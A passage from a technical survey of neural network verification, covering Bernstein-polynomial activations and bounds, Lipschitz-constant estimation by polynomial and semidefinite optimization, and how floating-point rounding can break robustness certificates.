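| Convolutional B | 95 / 94 | 77 / 85 | 49 / 49 | 37 / 35 |
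| Convolutional C | 87 / 89 | 72 / 87 | 38 / 51 | 32 / 38 |

The Bernstein networks are ahead in 11 of the 12 fully connected comparisons and tied in the other. On convolutional networks, ReLU is ahead in eight comparisons, Bernstein is ahead in two, and two are tied. So when both kinds of network are trained to be easier to verify, switching from ReLU to Bernstein activations brings no consistent gain, and on convolutional networks it lowers accuracy more often than it raises it.

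The comparison isn't perfectly even. The Bernstein networks had an additional setting to tune, the degree, and the parameter counts match only roughly, but the ReLU networks had the best of several verifiers. Neither set of results is close to the current best. Both kinds of network were trained on a short, fixed schedule, and Khedr and Shoukry say they do not claim state-of-the-art results. The best network here reached 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 66.04% for the best network in the 2026 competition benchmark.

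### Reachable sets beside ReLU networks

In control, the usual question is which states a system can reach. Errors matter even more there because the bounds after one time step are the starting set for the next. Khedr and Shoukry trained ReLU and Bernstein controllers for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, using the same data, architectures and training procedure. Over six time steps, Bern-IBP on the Bernstein controllers overestimated the volume of the reachable set much less than CROWN and α-CROWN did on the ReLU controllers.

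Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) give figures for a similar comparison in *RampoNN*. They trained networks to predict the next state of a water tank and a car engine, then bounded the predictions over a set of inputs, again using α-CROWN for the ReLU networks. The excess in the table is how much larger the bounding box is than the box around the sampled outputs.

| System | Hidden layers | ReLU: prediction error | ReLU: excess | Bernstein: prediction error | Bernstein: excess |
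|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 3 of 128 | 0.616 | 324% | 0.025 | 88% |
| Tank | 4 of 1,024 | 0.695 | 21,927% | 0.025 | 150% |
| Engine | 3 of 512 | 0.244 | 1,097% | 0.241 | 500% |
| Engine | 4 of 1,024 | 0.283 | 15,396% | 0.239 | 404% |
| Engine | 5 of 2,048 | 0.437 | 1,870,008% | 0.001 | 1,901% |

(The text of the paper gives 19% for the last Bernstein network. The volumes in its table imply 1,901%.)

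Neither kind of network had special training for verification, so this is the most direct evidence about the activation itself. But the networks in most pairs differ in more than their bounds. The percentages imply the same sampled volume for every network of a system, although the networks compute different functions, so if a poorly trained ReLU network really produces a wider range of outputs, the extra width also counts as looseness. The fairest comparison is the engine model with three layers of 512, where both networks predict about equally well. The ReLU network's bounding box is twice as large as the Bernstein network's in that case, a much smaller difference than in the bottom row.

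ReLU networks may get looser bounds because a ReLU's output bound grows with its input bound, so overestimates accumulate from layer to layer. The output of a Bernstein activation cannot exceed its largest coefficient, however loose its input bound is. This explanation is likelier than the one Tsujio and colleagues give, which is the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network, because α-CROWN doesn't enumerate pieces.

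RampoNN uses these bounds to look for dangerous behaviour in control software. A program that takes one of $k$ branches at each time step can follow $k^H$ sequences over $H$ steps. RampoNN bounds a safety score for whole groups of sequences and discards the groups whose score must be positive. It passes the rest to S-TaLiRo, which searches for violations by simulation. With a three-hour limit, a version with ReLU networks discarded almost nothing and found no violations. The Bernstein version found the most violations of any tool tested, and was the only one to find those that took ten steps to develop in the engine model.

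Discarding a group is sound only if the assumed limit on the neural model's prediction error is correct. The remaining groups have no proof, because S-TaLiRo's random search can miss a violation.

### Smaller networks for the same task

Albool, Gamal El-Din and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations*, argue that Bernstein networks need fewer neurons than ReLU networks. This would help verification, because a smaller network has fewer places where bounds can loosen. With $L$ layers of degree $n$, a Bernstein network is a polynomial of degree up to $n^L$, and they prove that its error in approximating a continuous function shrinks as $n^{-L}$. The standard error bound for ReLU networks shrinks much more slowly with depth.

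The proof makes the strong assumption that the network can represent the best polynomial of degree $n^L$. One network in the experiments has 28 inputs and five layers of degree 3. A general polynomial of degree $3^5 = 243$ in 28 variables has about $10^{38}$ coefficients, while the network has 72,578 parameters. The theorem therefore applies only to functions whose best approximation has a structure the network can represent.

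The experiments are more persuasive, though they don't test verification. On a particle physics dataset, that network classified better than a ReLU network with 9.8 million parameters. But the large ReLU network was hardly better than one with 3.2 million (0.8692 against 0.8671, where 1 is perfect), so its extra parameters helped little. The best Bernstein network needed about 20% more parameters than the smallest ReLU design.

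### The dependence between neurons

The main problem with interval propagation is that it loses precision in weighted sums, and even exact bounds on each activation cannot prevent this. Suppose two neurons both compute $t^2$ for the same $t$ in $[0, 1]$, and the output is their difference, which is always 0. Bern-IBP gives each neuron its exact range, $[0, 1]$, but then bounds the output by $[-1, 1]$.

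Training against Bern-IBP's bounds steers the weights towards networks where the lost dependence matters less. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) changes the bounds instead. It encloses each activation between two parallel lines, $st + \beta_1$ and $st + \beta_2$, and substitutes these backwards through the layers, as CROWN does. The slope $s$ is that of the straight line between the two ends of the curve. The offsets $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients of the activation minus $st$. For $t^2$ on $[0, 1]$ the slope is 1, so the offsets come from $t^2 - t$, the example above, and one subdivision gives $-0.25$ and 0. The terms in $t$ now cancel in the difference of the two neurons, which leaves $[-0.25, 0.25]$. The bound still isn't exact, because the two neurons' offsets are still treated as independent.

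Unlike most verification methods, BernBRS starts from a condition on the output and bounds the set of inputs that satisfy it. It computes an inner set, in which every input satisfies the condition, and an outer set, which contains every input that does. It splits either the inputs or the ranges of neurons, depending on which it estimates will reduce the error more.

Albool and Shoukry tested BernBRS on classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs (GTSRB) with up to 2.3 million parameters. The condition to certify was that the margin exceeded its median over a box around an image, so about half of each box satisfied it. As a baseline, they adapted an earlier method that uses CROWN's bounds and splits only the inputs. BernBRS certified between 2% and 85% of the region that satisfied the condition on average, depending on the network. In about the same time, the baseline certified nothing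 in any of 108 runs.

The same experiment shows how much training matters when the activation stays the same, in this case a polynomial of degree 9. The first training recipe keeps each activation increasing with a slope of at most 0.4 and restricts how unevenly the hidden weight matrices can stretch their inputs. The second adds interval bounds to the loss. For networks with four hidden layers, the table gives the average share of the true set that BernBRS certified at a radius of 8/255.

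| Images | Neurons per layer | Restricted slopes | Interval bounds in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 63% | 70% |
| MNIST | 500 | 48% | 14% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 43% | 16% |
| GTSRB | 500 | 37% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 65% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 48% | 2% |

The second recipe trained the networks for radii between 0.001 and 0.01, but the test radius is 0.031, so this is not a fair trial of that recipe. Still, the choice of training changed the result on the widest CIFAR-10 network by a factor of more than 20.

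A large certified share is also much weaker than a robustness proof. BernBRS often restricts a neuron to within four standard deviations of its average over random inputs, which excludes only about 0.006% of the box. But if a neuron weights 1,024 pixels equally, the most extreme input in the box puts its value about 55 standard deviations from the average, and attacks search for such unusual inputs.

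### When the verified network is a copy

Existing models rarely have Bernstein activations. To apply BernBRS to TinyBERT, a small language model, Albool and Shoukry trained a Bernstein network (the student) to imitate TinyBERT's last block and classifier, a method called distillation. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the student's output matched TinyBERT's on 99.2% of 872 test sentences.

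The researchers then took 43 sentences that both models classified correctly and let one word vary in each. The student receives a word as 312 numbers, and the input set was a box around the original word's numbers. The boxes contained 6,321 other vocabulary words. BernBRS proved that 6,320 of them leave the student's answer unchanged. When the researchers ran TinyBERT on all 6,321, its answer never changed.

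The proofs apply only to the student. Its agreement with TinyBERT was tested only on particular words, so the two models may disagree elsewhere in each box. Transferring a proof to TinyBERT would require a bound on the difference between the models that holds over the whole box and is smaller than the student's proven margin. RampoNN assumes such a bound for its models of physical systems. Establishing one for TinyBERT would mean verifying a property of TinyBERT itself, which the student was meant to make unnecessary.

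A second case study has a similar gap. It verifies the network that actually controls a simulated running robot, but replaces the simulator's physics with a linear approximation. BernBRS identifies starting states from which the approximate system is certain to fall. In one of the five falls studied, the approximation differed from the recorded motion by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the smaller input box.

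### Bounding an ordinary ReLU network with polynomials

Bernstein polynomials can also bound ReLU networks. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) uses the ReLU's values at equally spaced points as the coefficients of a Bernstein polynomial, which always lies on or above the ReLU. On $[-1, 1]$ with degree 2, the coefficients are 0, 0 and 1, which gives $(1+t)^2/4$. Its largest error is 0.25, at $t = 0$, where the upper edge of the triangle relaxation is off by 0.5. Moving the curve down by 0.25 gives a lower bound.

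For the interval $[-6, 10]$, they report that the area between the two curves is 37.5 for degree 2, 28.1 for degree 3 and 16.9 for degree 8, against 80 for the triangle. But 80 is the area between the triangle's upper edge and a flat line at zero. The triangle relaxation with both of its lower edges has an area of only 30, so by this measure the polynomial is tighter only from degree 3 upwards. A later version, *BERN-NN-IBF* by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, chooses the lower curve separately. For degree 2, the best lower curve on this interval is $t(t+6)/16$, which reduces the area to 26.7.

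BERN-NN carries these curves through the network as polynomials in its inputs, so it keeps much of the dependence that Bern-IBP loses. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues report that BERN-NN's bounds on neural controllers were about half the size of α-CROWN's, and that it handled networks with more than 1,000 neurons in under two minutes.

The drawback is the number of coefficients. With degree-2 curves, each layer doubles the degree, so four layers give degree 16. A polynomial with degree 16 in each of six inputs has $17^6$ coefficients, about 24 million, and one with twelve inputs has about 580 trillion. In BERN-NN-IBF, Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues therefore store the coefficients in two-dimensional arrays instead of an array with one dimension per input. They report that the new version is faster than BERN-NN and gives tighter bounds than both BERN-NN and linear methods.

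This approach would need no approximation for a network that is already polynomial, and it would keep every dependence between neurons. However, the full array for a polynomial of degree 2 in each of 784 pixels has $3^{784}$ entries, or about $10^{374}$.

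## How does polynomial optimization bound a Lipschitz constant?

A bound on how fast the margin can fall gives a radius within which the margin stays positive. Polynomial optimization can compute such a bound, and the best-known method of this kind is LiPopt. LiPopt handles networks with smooth activations such as ELU (the exponential linear unit), not polynomial networks. The polynomial comes only from replacing each activation's slope with a variable between 0 and 1.

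### From a constant to a radius

Suppose the margin $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in some norm. If an input $z$ is at most $\epsilon$ away from the original image $z_0$, then

$$g(z) \ge g(z_0) - L\epsilon,$$

so the network is robust if $g(z_0) > L\epsilon$. A margin of 3 and a constant of 20 certify every radius below 0.15. Once we know $L$, certifying another image takes a single run of the network, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed for this kind of certification, points out.

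Any upper bound on $L$ gives a valid certificate, but a bound twice the true constant halves the certified radius. Random sampling gives lower bounds on $L$, which cannot certify robustness but do show how much a given upper bound could still improve.

For a differentiable function, $L$ is the largest size of the gradient over the input set. If we measure perturbations by the largest change to any pixel (the max norm), the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its partial derivatives, because an attacker can move every pixel in its most harmful direction at once.

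The quickest upper bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. In the max norm, the constant of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and an activation whose slope stays between 0 and 1 contributes a factor of at most 1. Take a network with hidden weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and output weights $(1, 1)$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(x_1 + x_2) + \sigma(x_1 - x_2).$$

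Both layers have norm 2, so the product is 4. Multiplying the norms assumes that one small change to the input can move both neurons as far as possible. But the first neuron moves furthest when $x_1$ and $x_2$ change in the same direction, and the second when they change in opposite directions, so no single change does both.

### The norm-gradient polynomial

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, introduced LiPopt to take such conflicts into account. They start from the chain rule. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes of the two activations at the current input, the partial derivatives of $f$ are

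$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = s_1 + s_2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = s_1 - s_2.$$

ELU returns $t$ for positive $t$ and $e^t - 1$ otherwise, so its slope is always between 0 and 1. LiPopt ignores how the slopes depend on the input and lets each one take any value in that range. It also needs the sum of absolute values to be a polynomial, so it multiplies each partial derivative by a new variable between $-1$ and 1. The largest value of $t_1 a$ over $t_1 \in [-1, 1]$ is $|a|$. The result is the norm-gradient polynomial,

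$$p = t_1(s_1 + s_2) + t_2(s_1 - s_2),$$

and its maximum is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For any two numbers, $|s_1 + s_2| + |s_1 - s_2|$ is twice the larger absolute value, so the maximum is 2, half the product of the layer norms. Here the bound is exact, because at the input $(1, 0)$ both slopes are 1 and the gradient is $(2, 0)$.

For a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_d$ and one output, the same steps give

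$$p = t^\top W_1^\top\, \mathrm{diag}(s_1)\, W_2^\top\, \mathrm{diag}(s_2) \cdots W_d^\top,$$

where each $s_i$ now holds the slopes of a whole layer. The degree is $d$, one for $t$ and one for each hidden layer.

The bound is not always exact, because the slopes in a real network depend on each other. The function $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x-1)$ has derivative $s_1 + s_2$, so the polynomial bound is 2. But no input makes both slopes equal to 1, and with ELU the true constant is $1 + e^{-1}$, about 1.37.

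To certify robustness at one image, we need only a constant that holds near that image, where the slopes have narrower ranges. Suppose the first example uses ELU and the input stays within 0.5 of $(-2, 0)$ in each coordinate. Interval bounds put both neurons' inputs between $-3$ and $-1$, so neither slope exceeds $e^{-1}$, and the bound on the Lipschitz constant falls from 2 to 0.74.

### Proving that nothing exceeds the bound

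We could find the maximum in the example by hand, but maximising such a polynomial is NP-hard in general. LiPopt instead looks for a number $\lambda$ and a proof that $\lambda - p$ is never negative on the box. This proof, called a positivity certificate, is an identity that makes the sign obvious.

Krivine's certificate uses only variables between 0 and 1, so we first write $t_1 = 2a - 1$ and $t_2 = 2b - 1$. For $\lambda = 2$, one can then check by multiplying out that

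$$2 - p = 2s_1(1-a) + 2b(1-s_1) + 2(1-b)(1-s_2) + 2s_2(1-a).$$

Every factor on the right is at least 0 when the variables are between 0 and 1, so $p$ never exceeds 2. By Krivine's theorem, every polynomial that is strictly positive on the box $[0,1]^n$ can be written in this way, as a sum of products of the factors $x_j$ and $1 - x_j$ with non-negative weights. The Bernstein polynomials of the previous section are also products of these factors, so if a polynomial has no negative Bernstein coefficients, its Bernstein form is already a Krivine certificate.

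LiPopt finds the weights with a linear program. It lists all products with at most $k$ factors, gives each an unknown non-negative weight, and requires the two sides to have the same coefficient for every monomial. These conditions are linear in the weights and $\lambda$, so a solver can minimise $\lambda$. In the example, $k = 2$ gives 45 products and 15 equations.

No certificate exists if $k$ is smaller than the degree of $p$. Once $k$ reaches that degree, raising it further never loosens the bound, and the bounds converge to the maximum of $p$. They may not converge to the network's Lipschitz constant, because $p$ leaves out the dependence between slopes and a certificate for $p$ can't account for it.

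The number of products grows as $n^k$, where $n$ is the number of variables. For a network on MNIST with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, $n$ is 884, which gives more than 1.5 million products for $k = 2$ and more than 900 million for $k = 3$.

### Leaving out useless products

The certificate above never has to multiply $s_1$ by $s_2$, because $p$ is a sum of two parts, one with $s_1$, $a$ and $b$ and the other with $s_2$, $a$ and $b$. Latorre and colleagues generalize this by dividing the variables into overlapping groups, called cliques, so that each part of $p$ involves only variables from one clique. They then keep only the products whose factors all come from the same clique. Each neuron in the last hidden layer has its own clique, made up of that neuron and everything in earlier layers that feeds into it.

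In the example, this removes only 4 of the 45 products, because both neurons are connected to both inputs. It removes a much larger share when each neuron is connected to only part of the image. If each of the 100 hidden neurons in the MNIST network had 20 incoming connections, a clique would have 21 variables, and at most 1.4 million products would remain for $k = 3$ instead of more than 900 million. Convolutional networks have this structure by design, and engineers can often create it in other networks by pruning, which means setting the smallest weights to zero and training the rest further.

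For the bounds to converge as before, any variables a clique shares with earlier cliques must also all lie inside a single one of them. The cliques of a pruned network may violate this condition. LiPopt's bound is then still valid, but raising $k$ may no longer bring it down to the maximum of $p$.

Latorre and colleagues compared LiPopt with a semidefinite relaxation of the same problem. A semidefinite program is like a linear program, except that its unknowns form a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. In effect, this relaxation replaces numbers by vectors of length at most 1 and products by dot products. To see what that does to the example, write $s_i = (r_i + 1)/2$, which gives

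$$p = t_1 + \tfrac12\big(r_1(t_1 + t_2) + r_2(t_1 - t_2)\big).$$

The large bracket is at most 2 when the variables are numbers between $-1$ and 1, but it can reach $2\sqrt2$ when they are vectors, with $t_1$ and $t_2$ perpendicular. The semidefinite bound is therefore $1 + \sqrt2$, about 2.41, which is looser than the linear program's 2 but much tighter than 4.

The same order appears on a trained network. Latorre and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and pruned 95% of its weights without losing accuracy. These are the bounds for the score of the digit 8, in the max norm:

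| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Sampled gradients (lower bound) | 84.2 |
| LiPopt, $k = 4$ | 88.3 |
| LiPopt, $k = 3$ | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 98.8 |
| Product of layer norms | 691.5 |

The true constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3, so LiPopt's best bound is at most 5% too high. With a margin of 10, a constant of 88.3 would certify a radius of 0.113, while a constant of 691.5 would certify only 0.014. However, this network is small and heavily pruned, the case that suits LiPopt best.

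### An exact description of ReLU

LiPopt's starting formula requires a differentiable function, which rules out ReLU. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, proved that the same approach is sound for ReLU networks, and they replaced the loose condition $0 \le s \le 1$ by an exact one. A ReLU is not a polynomial, but polynomial equations and inequalities describe it completely. The output $y$ for input $x$ satisfies

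$$y(y - x) = 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \ge 0.$$

The equation leaves only $y = 0$ and $y = x$, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. The slope $u$ has a similar description:

$$u(u - 1) = 0, \qquad (u - \tfrac12)\,x \ge 0.$$

The first condition makes $u$ either 0 or 1, and the second makes it 1 for positive $x$ and 0 for negative $x$. These conditions make the slopes depend on the input again. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$, the first slope can be 1 only if $x \ge 0$ and the second only if $x \le -1$. They are therefore never both 1, and the bound falls from 2 to the true constant, 1.

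The description is exact for each neuron but not always for the network. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But at $x = 0$ the conditions allow both slopes to be 1, which gives a bound of 2. A neuron whose input is zero can therefore make the bound too high, but never too low.

Chen and colleagues' certificate is also different. It uses sums of squares, some of them multiplied by the polynomials in the constraints, instead of products of $x_j$ and $1 - x_j$. An earlier example used this kind of certificate in one variable, writing $x^2 - x + 0.3$ as $(x - 0.5)^2 + 0.05$ to prove that it is positive. A semidefinite program searches for the squares, and Lasserre's hierarchy is the sequence of such programs with squares of increasing degree.

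Its second level is already too large for images. The condition that ties a neuron's slope to its input involves every pixel that feeds into the neuron, so a clique for MNIST has 785 variables and its matrix has 309,291 rows. Chen and colleagues call the problem nearly sparse, because the cliques would be small without these conditions. They leave the conditions out when forming the cliques, and use second-level matrices only for the resulting small cliques. One first-level matrix covers all the variables, and each omitted condition is added back as a single linear inequality. They describe this as a heuristic. All its bounds are valid, but higher levels are not guaranteed to converge to the exact maximum.

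The table compares the two methods on random networks with 80 inputs and one hidden layer of 80 neurons. The first column gives the width of the band of non-zero weights, so the last row is for the fully connected network. Times are in seconds.

| Band width | Chen and colleagues | Time | LiPopt, $k = 3$ | Time | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.45 | 3.1 | 1.55 | 2.4 | 1.05 |
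| 40 | 2.05 | 7.8 | 2.86 | 10.4 | 1.56 |
| 60 | 2.41 | 8.6 | 3.85 | 21.0 | 1.65 |
| 80 | 2.68 | 9.8 | 4.68 | 71.5 | 1.86 |

On the fully connected network, the new method gives a bound of 2.68 in about 10 seconds, compared with LiPopt's 4.68 in 71 seconds. LiPopt's linear programs grow with the number of connections, while the new method's semidefinite programs hardly do. With $k = 4$, LiPopt ran out of memory on every network except the sparsest, where it reached 1.43 after 128 seconds. That is slightly better than the new method's 1.45, even though LiPopt lets the slopes vary freely. So the exact description of ReLU cannot have mattered much on that network, and the choice of certificate may explain a good part of the difference on the others.

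The comparison is less clear with two hidden layers. On a fully connected network with 40 inputs and layers of 40 and 10 neurons, the new method could use only its first level. It gave an upper bound of 2.05 in 174 seconds, while LiPopt gave 3.57 in 6 seconds. The sampled lower bound was 0.62. Each figure comes from a single random network.

### What changes for a polynomial network

*Lipschitz Thinking* notes that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant. Polynomial networks are another exception. For example, the slope of $x^2$ is $2x$, which has no upper limit. The gradient of any polynomial of degree 2 or more is a non-constant polynomial, so it is unbounded on the whole space. The global constant is therefore infinite, and only a constant for a bounded set of inputs makes sense. This restriction matters little for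 images, because pixel values are bounded.

A polynomial network's gradient is already a polynomial in the input, so we don't need the free variables that LiPopt uses for the slopes. Within a bounded set, the local Lipschitz constant is exactly the maximum of $t^\top \nabla g(z)$ over $t \in [-1,1]^d$ and all $z$ in the set. But for a degree-4 network on MNIST, this problem has 1,568 variables, and Krivine's certificate would need about 4 trillion products. Cliques would not help a fully connected network much, since every neuron depends on the whole image.

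For networks with power activations, we can also keep LiPopt's formulation and adjust the range of each slope. For example, the network $4z_1z_2$ from the first section is the difference of two squaring neurons, $(z_1 + z_2)^2$ and $(z_1 - z_2)^2$. If both inputs lie in $[-1, 1]$, both neurons receive values in $[-2, 2]$, so their slopes $s_1$ and $s_2$ lie in $[-4, 4]$. The partial derivatives of the network are $s_1 - s_2$ and $s_1 + s_2$, and their absolute values add up to at most 8, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

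For networks that multiply signals, Zhu, Latorre and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant improves polynomial nets*, proved a much cheaper bound. If $f(z) = C\,(U_1 z * U_2 z * \cdots * U_k z)$, where $*$ multiplies entry by entry, and every input lies in $[-1, 1]$, then the constant in the max norm is at most

$$k\,\|C\| \prod_{i=1}^k \|U_i\|.$$

Each matrix norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights, as before. The factor $k$ comes from the product rule, which turns the derivative of a product of $k$ factors into a sum of $k$ terms. A similar bound holds for a recursive design that mixes the neurons between steps.

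Like the product of layer norms, this bound has the weakness of depending on how the network represents the function. Writing $4z_1z_2$ as the difference of two squares gives $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 16$, twice the true constant. Writing it as 4 times the product of $z_1$ and $z_2$ gives $2 \cdot 4 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 8$, which is exact.

Zhu and colleagues used their bound mainly for training. Every few training steps, they shrank any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen limit. This improved both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack on several image datasets. A stricter limit gave more accuracy under attack but lost some ordinary accuracy. Few, if any, later papers seem to give Lipschitz bounds for polynomial networks.

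Even an exact local Lipschitz constant can give a poor certificate for a polynomial. Take the margin $g(z) = 0.2 + z_1^2 - z_1z_2$ from the VPN example, with both inputs in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The partial derivatives are $2z_1 - z_2$ and $-z_1$, and the sum of their absolute values reaches its maximum of 2 at $(0.5, -0.5)$, so the constant is 2. The certificate guarantees that the margin is at least $0.2 - 2 \cdot 0.5 = -0.8$. The true minimum is 0.1375, plain intervals gave a lower bound of $-0.05$, and a quadratic correction based on second derivatives gave 0.096. The Lipschitz bound is loose because it assumes the steepest slope over the whole distance, while the margin is flat at the centre of the box and steep only near some of its corners. For radius $r$ the constant is $4r$, so the certificate proves the margin positive up to $r = 0.22$, a quarter of the radius at which the margin reaches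 zero.

### Which estimators scale

Sparse polynomial optimization has not become the usual way to bound large networks. Most of the methods that scale further measure perturbations by Euclidean distance and build on LipSDP, from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). LipSDP compares two inputs directly instead of using the gradient. If an activation has slopes between 0 and 1 and its input changes by $\Delta v$, its output changes by some $\Delta y$ between 0 and $\Delta v$, so

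$$\Delta y\,(\Delta y - \Delta v) \le 0.$$

LipSDP gives each neuron's inequality a non-negative weight and searches for weights that together prove a bound on the change in the network's output. The weights prove the bound if one large matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Using a single weight for each layer takes less compute but gives a looser bound.

Converting a Euclidean bound to the max norm multiplies it by $\sqrt d$ for $d$ inputs. The first example network in this section has a Euclidean constant of 2, so the converted bound is 2.83, but its true max-norm constant is also 2. For 784 pixels the factor is 28, which is why Latorre and colleagues left LipSDP out of their MNIST comparison. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) includes a version of LipSDP that works directly in the max norm.

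The matrix in LipSDP grows with the depth of the network, and much of the later work tries to avoid handling the whole matrix at once. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) exploits the pattern of zeros in the matrix, much as LiPopt exploits cliques. ECLipsE works through the network layer by layer, so its computation grows only in proportion to the depth. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, while EP-LipSDP keeps LipSDP's optimal bound by turning the problem into one about eigenvalues.

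These methods give global bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends ECLipsE to small regions by computing a separate slope range for each neuron. For very small regions, its bounds come close to the size of the gradient at the centre, which is the lowest any valid bound can be. Its certificate works with any slope range, so it should also cover networks with power activations on a bounded region, though not networks that multiply different signals.

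*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, describes a general trade-off between speed and guarantees. LipMIP, which uses mixed-integer programming, is exact for ReLU networks on bounded regions but slow to compute. CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients, is fast and often close to the true constant but does not give a certified bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that methods based on LipSDP are still far less scalable than multiplying the layer norms.

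For very large networks, the crude product is still useful if the training or design of the network makes it tight. If the training loss penalises a small margin relative to the product of norms, the network learns weights for which the product is not too loose. Designers can also keep every weight matrix orthogonal. Such a matrix preserves Euclidean distances, so its norm is exactly 1, and the product stays at 1 at any depth. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to billion-parameter models. As with the verified ReLU classifiers earlier, these results are little evidence about networks trained only for accuracy, for which the product can be too large by a factor of eight, as on the pruned MNIST network, or much more.

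### Does the proof survive rounding?

A proof about exact arithmetic can fail for a deployed network because of rounding, and Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that the slack in a Lipschitz bound is not always large enough to prevent this. Using a certifier that is formally verified for exact arithmetic, he found pairs of inputs that refute its certificates on all three ordinary networks he tested. The radii were at most about two millionths, and he found no such failure for unmodified test images at the usual radii.

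The failures become serious if an attacker controls the weights. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and constants added to neurons don't affect the Lipschitz bound. But the standard 32-bit format can only represent numbers near one million in steps of about 0.06, so the rounding errors are large compared with the class scores. The modified network was 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network classifies differently. On a similarly modified CIFAR-10 network, he refuted 370 certificates, 7.9% of the total.

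A larger Lipschitz constant can't repair this. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a network that rounds has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds separate error terms:

$$\hat g(z_0) > L\epsilon + E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}.$$

Here $\hat g(z_0)$ is the computed margin, $E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds its rounding error, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds the rounding error at every other input within the radius. Before deployment, one can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and use the measured differences to tighten the error terms. The table shows verified accuracy in percent. EMNIST-ByClass contains handwritten characters in 62 classes.

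| Images | Radius | Accuracy | Assuming exact arithmetic | Sound for 32 bits | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Accounting for rounding lowers the results by about a percentage point or less, except on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, and the Euclidean norm of a CIFAR-10 image is about 200 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Network size doesn't explain the larger drop on CIFAR-10, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture.

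The check takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop. For comparison, Murray ran ERAN, a verifier that propagates linear bounds and can account for rounding, on a smaller set of perturbations. It verified 41.26% of CIFAR-10 images under exact arithmetic but only 3.00% when it accounted for 32-bit rounding, even though the test undercounted rounding errors.

Murray's theorem requires activations that have a finite Lipschitz constant and that the computer evaluates without rounding. ReLU meets both conditions, but a square meets neither. Polynomial optimization could also help here. Magron and Wang (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, describe how to bound the rounding error of a program that evaluates a polynomial. Rounding multiplies the result of each operation by $1 + e$, where $e$ is a small unknown error, so the total error is a polynomial in the inputs and the unknown errors.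 For a polynomial with six inputs and 15 operations, a sparse semidefinite program proved a bound of 760 times the machine precision in 0.15 seconds. Interval arithmetic was eight times faster but gave a looser bound of 922 times the machine precision. A degree-2 network on MNIST would be far harder, because with 784 inputs the same relaxation needs about 16 billion variables for every operation that rounds.

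## How many candidate solutions must an exact method examine?

An exact method must find every point on the decision boundary that could be nearest to the input. For a generic polynomial of degree 3 or more, the number of these candidates grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Alexandr and colleagues developed such a method and worked out how the count depends on the network's architecture. Their method computes the input's Euclidean distance from the boundary, which is the largest radius at which the input is robust, whereas VPN tests one perturbation radius at a time.

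### The equations for the nearest point

Let $\xi$ be the input and $g$ the margin over one rival class. For a polynomial network, the points where $g(x) = 0$ form an algebraic surface. At the nearest of them, the line back to $\xi$ must be perpendicular to the surface, because otherwise a small move along the surface would bring the point closer. The gradient of $g$ is also perpendicular to the surface, so there is a number $\lambda$ with

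$$x - \xi + \lambda \nabla g(x) = 0, \qquad g(x) = 0.$$

These are $n + 1$ polynomial equations in $n + 1$ unknowns, where $n$ is the number of inputs. Their solutions are the critical points of the distance.

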